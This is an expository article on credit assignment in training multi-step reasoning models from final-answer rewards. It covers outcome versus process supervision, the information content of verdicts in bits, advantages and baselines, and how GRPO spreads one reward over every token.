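# Learning multi-step reasoning from the final answer alone: credit assignment and the need for training data

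## Multi-step systems and the signals that train them

A multi-step reasoning system is a computer program that reaches an answer through a series of steps, each of which may depend on earlier ones. Some question-answering programs look up several facts before they reply. Language models write out their working before they state a result, and software agents search the web or run code over many turns. Engineers can train all of these systems by judging only the final answer, which is often easier to check than the steps that led to it. However, this does not show which steps caused the success or failure. Researchers call the problem of identifying those steps *credit assignment*.

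*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) tests a system on short synthetic stories. In one story, Sam enters the kitchen, picks up an apple, goes to the bedroom and drops the apple, and the question is where the apple is now. To answer "bedroom", a system has to ignore the kitchen and find the sentence in which Sam drops the apple, then the sentence that gives Sam's location at that moment.

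Each of those two look-ups is a *step*, an intermediate act of the system. In a language model a step might be a line of reasoning, and in an agent a call to a search engine. An *attempt* is one complete run from the problem to the final answer (papers also call it a "rollout" or "trajectory"). The *policy* is the learned rule that gives the probability of each possible next step, and a *reward* is a numerical score for what the system did. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, distinguishes tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), segments of reasoning, turns of interaction and whole episodes. The choice greatly affects how many steps an attempt has, because attempts can contain many tokens: about 500 for an easy school problem, 10,000 to 30,000 or more for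 a hard competition problem, and often over 100,000 for an agent's task.

*Outcome supervision* is training in which only the final result carries a label or a reward. In *process supervision* the steps carry labels or rewards too, or the trainer shows them to the learner. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define the reward versions as two formats of data. Write $s_h$ for the situation before step $h$, $a_h$ for the step taken there, and $H$ for the number of steps. The two kinds of record are then

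$$\text{outcome: } (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, R), \qquad \text{process: } (s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, r_H),$$

with $R = r_1 + \dots + r_H$. The outcome record keeps the total and drops the parts. One consequence is easy to miss. If every $r_h$ is zero until the last step, and the last one is just the verdict on the answer, then both records hold the same information. Step rewards add something only where a person or a program has actually judged the steps.

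### Three ways to train on reasoning problems

The phrase "trained from answers alone" covers two quite different procedures, and people sometimes confuse both with training on complete solutions.

The system that Sukhbaatar and colleagues built is a *differentiable pipeline*: every operation between question and answer is smooth, so a small change in any internal weight produces a small, calculable change in the output. The system turns the question into a list of numbers $u$ and each sentence $i$ of the story into two such lists, $m_i$ and $c_i$. It then measures how well each sentence matches the question and blends the sentences in proportion:

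$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(u^\top m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i c_i .$$

The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The system adds the blend $o$ to $u$ and looks through the story again, three times in the standard version, before it predicts an answer word. Because the system blends the sentences instead of picking one, backpropagation can calculate which way to adjust each weight at each look-up to reduce the error in the answer. Every step therefore receives its own correction, although nobody has labelled any of the steps. The earlier Memory Networks picked the single best sentence at each look-up. Backpropagation doesn't work through a hard choice like this, so people had to mark the relevant sentences for training.

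However, the corrections only indicate which small changes to the current weights would reduce the error. On some tasks, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that training failed badly or succeeded depending on the random starting weights, so they trained ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

When a language model answers the apple question, it has to choose definite words, and the program that compares its answer with the key returns only yes or no. No error can flow back through either step, so training has to rely on *reward on the system's own attempts*. In the form *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model samples several attempts at a question, a verifier gives each one a 1 or a 0, and an update makes the attempts with a 1 more likely and the others less likely (a policy gradient is the usual rule). *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because,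 for many tasks, nobody can easily demonstrate the right path, but anyone with the answer key or a set of software tests can check the final result.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known early case, a model called R1-Zero from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its trainers skipped the usual stage of teaching the model to imitate written solutions. They rewarded correct final answers and a format that kept the reasoning inside tags, and they placed no other constraint on the reasoning. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An attempt could be tens of thousands of tokens long, and the only feedback on its mathematics was whether the final answer was correct.

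The remaining option is to train on *worked traces*, which are full examples of correct steps. The learner trains to reproduce each trace token by token, so it has a target at every token rather than only at the end. This is a form of process supervision, but unlike a score on the learner's own steps, a trace shows a good path without identifying the mistakes that this learner tends to make. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems, to fine-tune its main model and train several smaller ones.

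In practice, one procedure can supply the training data for another. DeepSeek got its reasoning traces from a model it had already trained by reinforcement learning, rather than from mathematicians. It sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those that passed a check, which again was mostly outcome supervision, based on the final answer. A trace kept this way can therefore contain a bad step that did not change the final answer.

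### Where the credit-assignment problem comes from

Learning from reward is about as old as the idea of machine intelligence. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) traces it to a suggestion that Alan Turing made in 1948 but did little to develop. In 1954, Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated this kind of learning in a neural network on a digital computer, and Marvin Minsky described an analogue version in his doctoral dissertation.

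Minsky described the credit assignment problem in his 1961 essay "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but the result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky thought that dividing the credit equally among them would work only if they were nearly independent, and that systems of that kind could not solve much. His example was a program by Richard Friedberg that wrote random 64-instruction programs and, whenever one worked, reinforced each of its instructions separately. It learned a few trivial tasks and took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky proposed giving credit for reaching subgoals and training on gradually harder problems, and both methods are still used.

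Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used another remedy, adjusting its evaluation of a position by comparing it with its evaluation a little later in the game. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, turned this into a general method with proofs. If a forecaster says on Monday that Saturday has a 50% chance of rain, and on Tuesday says 75%, the conventional approach waits until Saturday and corrects every forecast against the actual weather. Temporal-difference learning raises the forecast made on days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available. The simplest version replaces the error $z - P_t$, where $z$ is the outcome and $P_t$ is the prediction at time $t$, with $P_{t+1} - P_t$.

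An estimate can be a better training signal than the actual outcome, as an example from Sutton shows. A player reaches a position never seen before, moves from it into one that has lost 90% of the time, and then wins by luck. Learning from the outcome alone rates the new position as good. Temporal-difference learning rates it as bad because it led to a bad position, which is the sounder inference from one game. In Sutton's experiments on a simple random walk, every version that gave extra weight to recent predictions beat the version equivalent to learning from outcomes alone. Step-level signals that come from estimates always carry some risk of being misleading, however. In this example, if players who reach the bad position from the new one always happen to win, the estimate for the bad position is wrong in their case.

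### Four ways to count training data

Allen Newell, whom Minsky quoted with approval, doubted that "win, lose or draw" held enough information to permit learning over any available time scale. Whether he was right depends on what one counts, and a claim that some method "needs little data" means next to nothing until that is settled. There are at least four candidates:

- distinct problems, the number of different questions the learner meets;
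- human labels, whether a person supplies one answer per problem, one mark per step or an entire solution;
- sampled attempts, the number of complete runs the learner makes during training;
- tokens or computation, the amount of text processed or arithmetic performed.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) writes the number of attempts in training a system on its own attempts as $C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$, where $B_p$ is the number of problems per batch, $n$ the number of attempts per problem and $M$ the number of updates. It counts attempts rather than tokens because nobody can reliably predict how long a model's attempts will become. R1-Zero's training used 32 problems per batch, 16 attempts per problem and 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* lists only about 80,000 reasoning problems for its reinforcement learning.

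In the most lopsided case, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematical model on a single problem, as described in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch, and the model made eight attempts per copy. Its score on the MATH500 test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems. The experiment used about as few problems and human labels as possible, but it took over a million attempts at that one problem. The model made 1,024 attempts in each round of sampling, with eight updates after every round, and training ran for well over a thousand rounds.

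The label did not have to be exact. The answer to another problem that worked as the only training example is a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before this training, the model already answered 12.7 more than half the time. This suggests that much of the training drew out an ability the model already had. In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues attribute all but 8.6 points of the 37.6-point gain to correcting the format of the model's answers, which also supports this interpretation. The result is not evidence that one problem can teach mathematics.

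Extra attempts can replace new problems only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the budget and then levels off. In one series they tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem, and 512 remained the best choice. They argue that we should expect some ceiling like this when the starting model and the set of problems are fixed.

A learner that imitates worked traces makes no attempts of its own during training, but for DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, another model had to generate the reasoning beforehand. Those examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or some 4.3 billion tokens for one pass through the set. The differentiable pipeline needs no sampled attempts at all, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 or 10,000 problems per task.

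*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) further divides computation into generating attempts, updating the model and evaluating rewards. Evaluation takes almost no computation when a program compares two numbers, but a great deal when the scorer is a large model, as a process reward model (a learned scorer of single steps) usually is. A recipe that uses most of its computation on scoring can be the better choice for one training target and wasteful for another.

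### A ten-step example

Real attempts are too messy to calculate with, so it helps to have an artificial one. Take a problem whose solution has exactly ten steps. The system gets each step right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It never goes back to repair an error, and the final answer is right only if all ten steps are. The *pass rate*, the share of attempts that end in the right answer, is then

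$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107,$$

or a little more than one attempt in ten. This is a system that is good at every single step and fails nearly nine times out of ten. An attempt that fails still contains 7.8 correct steps on average, and outcome supervision gives it the same zero as an attempt that is nonsense from the first line.

None of the assumptions holds exactly for a modern language model. R1-Zero learned to stop partway through a solution, write "wait" and recheck its algebra, which the example doesn't allow. Steps are not independent either, since a model that has understood the problem tends to get most of them right together. If all ten were always right or wrong together, the pass rate would be 0.8. Some wrong steps also lead to right answers. All three departures raise the pass rate above 0.107, so the example underestimates how often a model succeeds. It also overstates what a right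 answer implies about the steps, because in the example a right answer guarantees that all ten are right.

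## How much information a final answer carries

Newell's complaint about "win, lose or draw" concerned the amount of information in a signal, and by then there was a way to measure it. In 1948 Claude Shannon defined the *surprisal* of an event with probability $p$ as $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and an event with one chance in eight carries 3. *Entropy* is the average surprisal over everything that might happen:

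$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Entropy is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out what happened.

A mathematics problem fixes its own answer, so nothing about the answer is uncertain once the question is given, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. A reasoner with unlimited time would gain zero bits from the answer key. The figures below therefore measure the uncertainty of a limited system, and take the probability of an answer to be the share of attempts in which the system gives it.

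### Seeing the answer and getting a verdict

Suppose a problem has one right answer, which the system gives with probability $p$, its pass rate. Seeing the answer then carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A verdict on an attempt has only two possible values. "Right" comes up with probability $p$ and carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, while "wrong" comes up with probability $1-p$ and carries $-\log_2(1-p)$. The average is

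$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A verdict carries at most this much information on average, and less if the learner can partly predict when its answer will be wrong. The formula peaks at 1 bit when $p$ is one half and falls to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1, which is one reason to train on problems that the system solves about half the time.

If a question has 1,000 equally likely answers, seeing the correct one gives a learner 9.97 bits of information. Being told only whether a guess is right gives an average of 0.011 bits, about 870 times less. A learner that rules out each wrong guess needs about 500 guesses, on average, to find the correct answer.

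On average, a verdict never carries more information than the answer, because anyone who has the answer can work out the verdict. The two formulas seem to contradict this at high pass rates. For $p = 0.9$ they give 0.47 bits for a verdict and 0.15 for the answer. Readers of an essay on this subject by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that this compares the surprisal of one particular answer, $-\log_2 p$, with an average, $h(p)$. If a system gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and both quantities are averaged over those beliefs, seeing the answer carries 1.49 bits and a verdict on a guess carries 0.91. The two are equal if the only possible answers are yes and no, because "wrong" in reply to "yes" is the same as being shown "no".

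Learning theorists call verdict-only training *bandit feedback*. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* that a learner guessing blindly among $K$ labels needs about $K$ verdicts to replace one labelled example, because it hits the true label once in $K$ tries. This factor of $K$ is close to the ratio of 870 for 1,000 answers. Daniely and Halbertal (2013) proved in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* that when one of the rules under consideration is exactly right, verdict-only feedback multiplies the error rate by at most $8K\log K$.

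Being told only whether an answer is right can also be nearly as useful as being shown the correct answer. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) showed that when the learner has only a modest number of candidate rules, its excess mistakes grow at essentially the same rate under either kind of feedback, apart from a one-time addition of about as many mistakes as there are rules. A guess among 1,000 unrelated answers is therefore close to the worst case. If a single rule generates the answers to many problems, feedback on one problem also rules out answers to others.

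### The ten-step example in bits

The ten-step system passes 10.7% of the time, so its final verdict carries 0.49 bits on average. A success carries 3.2 bits, but a failure, which happens nearly nine times out of ten, carries only 0.16. After a failure, the probability that any particular step was right falls from 80% to 78%.

Now suppose a checker reads each attempt from the top and marks the first error. Each step the checker reads is right with probability 0.8, so marking it right or wrong gives 0.72 bits. The checker reads 4.46 steps on average before finding an error or reaching the end, for a total of 3.2 bits. Marking all ten steps separately gives 7.2 bits, about fifteen times as much as the final verdict.

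This gap depends on how accurate the system is at each step. If each step were right with probability 0.933, the pass rate would be one half, and the final verdict would carry 1 bit, compared with 3.5 bits for the ten step verdicts together. If each step were right with probability 0.5, the final verdict would carry 0.011 bits, compared with 10.

### Bits per attempt and bits per token

Patel used this arithmetic to argue that reinforcement learning is a poor way to put information into a model. The information gained per unit of computation is the number of samples per unit of computation times the bits per sample. People had already noticed that each sample takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write out a whole attempt before it gets any reward. Patel added that each sample also carries little information. For example, an untrained model completing "The sky is" from a vocabulary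 of 100,000 tokens gets 16.6 bits from seeing "blue" but only about 0.0002 bits from being told whether its guess is right. It would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of guessing the right word at least once.

Patel also argued that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, which would mean that a model spends nearly all its training where verdicts carry almost no information. Several readers objected that scaling laws describe how errors shrink, rather than how successes grow. In their view, the climb from 90% to 99% deserves the extra room on the chart, and verdicts become useful much earlier in training. I find no evidence in the exchange that settles this, but either way, verdicts carry little information when pass rates are low.

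Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accounts for the length of attempts in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) by calculating information per token. He estimates that in pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, each token supplies about 3 bits for most of the run. A verdict at the end of 10,000 tokens of reasoning supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent's task that takes a million tokens, it supplies less than a millionth of a bit per token.

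Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at that American AI company, explains why a longer attempt doesn't bring more information. In the simplest policy gradient, the update from an attempt $\tau$ is

$$G = A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that would make the attempt more likely. It depends only on the model and on text the model wrote. The answer key affects the update only through a single number, the *advantage* $A$, which here is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same problem. Processing a signal can't add information about its source, so the update holds no more information about what earns a reward than $A$ does. With a right-or-wrong reward, $A$ carries about 1 bit per attempt, whatever the length of the attempt or the size of the model.

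At one bit per attempt, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Thinking Machines estimated that typical training text carries about 1 bit per token. At that rate, DeepSeek's 800,000 worked examples would carry about 4.3 billion bits.

If verdicts carry so little information, a model should need very few parameters to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines tested this by freezing a model with 8 billion parameters and training only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, with about 3 million. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, this did as well as training the whole model. The result is consistent with the argument but does not confirm the figure of 1 bit, because 3 million parameters could hold far more than the 320,000 bits that the training could have supplied. The limit applies only to policy gradients. A learner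 that also trained to predict what it observes along the way, such as the results of its searches, could get more information from the same attempt.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, objects both to how little information a final answer carries and to how training uses it. In an interview with Patel in October 2025, he described training on outcomes as "sucking supervision through a straw". He imagined a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, of which three reach the right answer. (Those hundred verdicts carry at most 19 bits in total.) Training then makes every token of the three successful attempts more likely, including any wrong turns before the answer. A person would instead review the solution and work out which parts had gone well. Karpathy still thinks reinforcement learning is better than what came before it, because a model that only imitates people cannot discover solutions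 that nobody has shown it.

### What the bit count leaves out

These figures are upper limits, and a learner can fall far short of them. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* trained a small neural network to memorise one number. When the network was shown the number, it needed two attempts, however many possibilities there were. When it was told only whether its guess was right, it needed 19 attempts for 10 possibilities, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500, somewhat more than random guessing would take on average.

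The blogger also tried a reward based on how close each guess was. This carries far more information than a right-or-wrong verdict, and a perfect reasoner who knew the scoring rule could find the number in about three guesses. The network took 7,004 attempts with 10 possible numbers, and with 100 it had not succeeded after 10,000 attempts. The blogger thinks it settled on guesses that earned partial credit. In this toy experiment, the richer signal clearly produced slower learning, though the blogger's attempt to repeat it with language models failed for other reasons.

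Much of the information in a worked trace concerns wording. Suppose that the person writing a ten-step solution starts each step with "so", "hence" or "therefore", chosen at random. A learner trained to reproduce the text has to absorb 1.6 bits of style per step, or 16 bits per solution, more than twice the 7.2 bits that would identify the correct steps in an attempt. Much of the information in written feedback also concerns wording. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts the maximum for 1,024 tokens of feedback at about 17,600 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a mark from 1 to 10, but the feedback would reach that maximum only if every string of tokens, including gibberish, were equally likely. At 1 bit per token, it would carry about 1,000 bits, only some of them useful.

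Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, let training change only 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in a model with 7.6 billion parameters. When the model was trained with rewards on its own attempts, its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. When it was trained to imitate worked solutions using the same 13 numbers, it reached 83%, and imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. They argue that rewards are correlated only with the features of an attempt that affect success, so the other features average out over many attempts. A worked solution does not show the learner which of its features matter.

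The roughly 90,000 training attempts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, yet the whole change fitted into 208 bits. The size of the improvement is less certain. In the same paper's experiments with harder training problems, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, so part of the gain may come from how the researchers ran the test. The worked solutions also came from outside the model, which may have made them harder to imitate.

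Extra information does help when it concerns the learner's own attempts. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a similarly small add-on in two ways. One version learned from verdicts alone. The other received a signal on every token it wrote, supplied by a more fully trained copy of the model. On mathematics problems, the second version earned rewards about 10% higher after the same number of updates. However, that copy had to be trained first, using verdicts.

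Scores can rise even when the reward contains no information about the answers. Mao and colleagues rewarded attempts at random. One version of the OLMo-2 model started at 13.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs, because four of those runs reached 59% or more. Across twelve versions of the model, the average change ranged widely, from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. An earlier version gained only 4.3 points from random rewards but 79.5 from rewards based on correctness.

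Wang and colleagues' training on a single problem is a similar case. If the answer was one of a thousand plausible numbers, the million or so verdicts together held at most 10 bits about it, because anyone who knew the answer could have predicted every verdict. Both the single problem and the random rewards must mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had.

Computation can also produce knowledge that Shannon's measure doesn't count. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It started from the rules and a learning algorithm, which both take little space to write down. By Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, since its play follows from them. But for a learner with limited computing power, most of the learning can consist of working out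 the consequences of what it already has.

Finally, some bits are more useful than others. Ord raises this point against his own argument, noting that pre-training uses bits on the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge uses the same point to explain how reinforcement learning can work with so few bits. A verdict bears directly on whether the model did the task, while most of what a model learns by predicting text is unrelated to that task. Millidge adds that models often improve within ten updates, and that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than a policy gradient, even though imitation has a target at every token. He gives no figures for either claim. He also accepts that bits are scarce, and concludes that reinforcement learning can make small,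 very precise changes to a strong model but could not teach it a language from scratch.

Millidge describes the one bit in a verdict as all signal. That is fair for the attempt as a whole, but the policy gradient applies the bit to every step. After a failure in the ten-step example, the update makes the correct steps less likely along with the wrong ones.

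## Which steps deserve credit, and how one reward is spread over all of them

To separate the good steps of an attempt from the bad ones, a trainer needs some measure of what a single step contributes. Reinforcement learning builds that measure from the *value* of a situation, which is the expected final reward from that point onward. Let $R$ be 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a system that is in situation $s$, takes step $a$ and then follows its usual policy,

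$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s],\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

With a right-or-wrong reward, $V$ is the probability of success from the current state. The *action value* $Q$ is the probability of success once the system has taken step $a$, and the *advantage* $A$ is $Q - V$. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the advantage as how much better an action is than average. This average covers every step the policy might have taken, weighted by how often it takes each one.

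In the ten-step example, the value at the start is the pass rate, 0.107. A correct first step leaves nine to go and raises the value to $0.8^9 = 0.134$, so its advantage is 0.027. A wrong first step has an advantage of −0.107 because it lowers the value to zero. A correct tenth step that follows nine correct ones has a larger advantage, 0.2, because it raises the value from 0.8 to 1. If there was an earlier error, a correct tenth step has an advantage of zero.

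### Compared with what, and continued by whom

The advantage is one case of a more general idea. Zhang defines the credit of a step as a contrast: the expected reward with this step, minus the expected reward with a stated alternative $a'$, all else being equal. In symbols,

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a,\rho]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a',\rho],$$

where $\rho$ covers everything that happens afterwards, including who finishes the attempt and how the answer is checked. Changing $a'$ or $\rho$ changes the quantity itself, so two people can measure the credit of the same step perfectly and still disagree. A correct first step in the ten-step example can earn anything from 0 to 1:

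| Alternative step | Who finishes the attempt | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| the system's average choice | the same system | 0.027 |
| a wrong step | the same system | 0.134 |
| the system's average choice | a solver that makes no errors but cannot repair old ones | 0.2 |
| a wrong step | a solver that makes no errors but cannot repair old ones | 1 |
| a wrong step | a solver that makes no errors and repairs all old ones | 0 |

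The alternative a step is compared with matters just as much with a real model. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took 334 competition problems that a model with 4 billion parameters had failed 128 times out of 128, and had the model find the first wrong step in a failed attempt. The model succeeded in 0.071% of attempts when it continued from the wrong step, and in 0.073% when it went back and chose the step again. Compared with the model's own average choice, the wrong step therefore barely lowered the success rate, because the model rarely found anything better. With a corrected step in its place, 1.56% of attempts succeeded, so compared with the correction, the wrong step lowered the success rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The same model wrote the corrections, but it had a reference solution to compare its work with. Without one, its corrections raised the success rate only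 to 0.17%.

Keeping everything else equal is easy when the situation is a page of text, but much harder when it includes a website that has changed in the meantime.

Other definitions assign credit after an attempt is finished. Suppose the ten-step system has just succeeded. If a step's credit is the reward that would have been lost had that step alone been wrong, every step earns 1, and the credits add up to 10 for a reward of 1. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could join the solution. It gives each step 0.1, so the credits add up to the reward. *Hindsight advantage* compares how often the system takes a step with how often successful attempts contain it. The system takes the correct step 80% of the time, and every successful attempt contains it, so its credit is $1 - 0.8/1 = 0.2$ after a success and zero after a failure.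 Of the attempts that begin with a correct step, 13.4% succeed, so the average hindsight credit for that step is 0.027, the same as its ordinary advantage.

### Correct, useful and necessary steps

A step is *correct* if it is true and follows from what came before. It is *useful* if it raises the expected reward, and *necessary* if no alternative could have led to success. These properties don't always occur together. The survey of temporal credit assignment gives a simple example in which an agent's first move settles the result. Later moves can't change it, so none of them deserves credit, even in a perfect attempt.

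A step can be correct without being useful. If a system calculating the area of a triangle notes that 17 is prime, the remark is true but doesn't change its chance of success. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) looked for such passages by hiding parts of a model's reasoning and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. By this measure, chains of calculation mattered 11 times as much as scaffolding. For 3.5% of the passages, hiding them made the right answer more likely.

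An error that the system later repairs is still an error, but how much harm it does depends on the system. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success just before it writes $7 \times 8 = 54$, and it catches nine in ten such errors. If missing the error guarantees failure, the chance falls only to 54%, and returns to 60% when the model corrects the line. The same error would guarantee failure in the ten-step system, which never repairs anything.

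The credit for a lucky guess depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose a model would work out the answer to a four-option question correctly 60% of the time, but instead it guesses C and is right. If the guess counts as one step, it raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 1, an advantage of 0.4. If it counts as two, the decision to guess lowered the chance from 0.6 to 0.25, and the choice of C raised it from 0.25 to 1. Training on the two-step version discourages guessing and encourages answering C to this particular question.

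A failed step can still help a model find the right one. For example, a model might try to factor a quadratic into whole numbers, fail, conclude that the roots must be irrational and use the quadratic formula instead. If the failed attempt raised the chance of finding the formula from 0.5 to 0.7, its advantage was 0.2. The attempt was useful but not necessary, since the model could have started with the formula.

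### The policy gradient with one final reward

A trainer who sees only final answers knows none of these values, but can still make the system better on average. Write $\theta$ for the system's adjustable weights and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of attempt $\tau$. The aim is to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

Changing the weights changes how likely each attempt is, but not what it earns. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the direction of steepest improvement is

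$$\nabla J=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. (Replies from a search engine or other tool add factors that do not depend on $\theta$, and these drop out.) This gives

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

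The same $R$ multiplies every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents this as REINFORCE, an old method that language-model training has revived.

As it stands, the rule makes every step of a successful attempt more likely and ignores failures altogether. Trainers therefore subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the reward. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show why this leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible steps must add up to 1, so

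$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla 1=0,$$

and anything that multiplies this sum without depending on the step contributes nothing on average. With the value $V(s_t)$ as the baseline, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The advantage is therefore the contrast that a policy gradient needs. The number $R-b$ estimates it correctly on average, but is very noisy. In the ten-step example, attempts with a correct first step receive an average reward of 0.134. This is 0.027 above the pass rate, and that difference is exactly the advantage of the step. For any single attempt, however, $R-b$ is either $+0.893$ or $-0.107$.

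### GRPO gives every token the same number

*Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, gets its baseline by having the system attempt the same problem several times. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, attempt $i$ receives

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

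and the update applies this one number to every token in the attempt. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy.

If one of eight attempts by the ten-step system succeeds, the group's mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The successful attempt receives $0.875/0.331 = 2.65$, and each failure receives $-0.125/0.331 = -0.38$. Training then makes all ten steps of the successful attempt more likely and all seventy steps of the failures less likely, even though about 54 of those seventy were correct.

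The totals still favour the correct steps. These steps gain 26.5 from the success and lose about 20.5 from the failures, so most of the gain cancels out, leaving a net gain of about 6. The wrong steps occur only in the failures and lose about 6.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every $\hat A_i$ is zero, so the group supplies no learning signal, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes. This happens because the baseline is estimated from the group itself. A trainer who knew that the true pass rate was 0.107 would still give each failure −0.107. With groups of eight, every attempt fails in 40% of the ten-step system's groups, and in 99% of groups for a thirty-step version, which passes once in 800 attempts. On a set of olympiad-level problems, Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of groups had no success at the start of training. *Reasoning Curriculum*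 (2025) uses a variant called DAPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt, but it can discard the others only after the model has generated them.

Dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the update within one group, but the scale differs across problems, so unusual results get extra weight. When half the attempts succeed, every attempt receives $+1$ or $-1$. With eight attempts, a lone success receives $+2.65$ and a lone failure receives $-2.65$.

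### How many attempts reveal one step

A failed ten-step attempt barely raises the suspicion against any one step, from 20% to $0.2/(1-0.107)=22.4\%$. With thirty steps, it rises only to 20.02%.

A trainer can make up for weak evidence by collecting more attempts. Suppose that each of $H$ steps is right with probability $q$, and that someone sorts $N$ attempts at one problem by whether a chosen step was right. Attempts with the step wrong never succeed. The others, about $qN$ of them, succeed with probability $s=q^{H-1}$. The difference between the two pass rates is therefore $s$, and its standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/(qN)}$. Requiring the difference to be at least two standard errors gives

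$$N=\frac{4(1-s)}{q\,s}=\frac{4\,(1-q^{H-1})}{q^{H}}.$$

For $q=0.8$, this comes to about 32 attempts with ten steps and about 3,200 with thirty.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they amount to waiting for three or four successes and seeing that the step was right in all of them. If the step made no difference, it would still be right in all four of four successes 41% of the time. A stricter test, which calculates the standard error as if the step had no effect, needs about 130 attempts with ten steps and 12,900 with thirty. By either test, adding twenty steps multiplies the number of attempts needed by about a hundred.

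The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, that the system never repairs an error, and that the step has two recognisable versions, although real steps can be worded in many ways. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of growth for the policy gradient itself. In their simplified model, where each position in the chain has its own parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of attempts times the pass rate. The number of attempts needed to keep that ratio steady grows exponentially with the number of steps.

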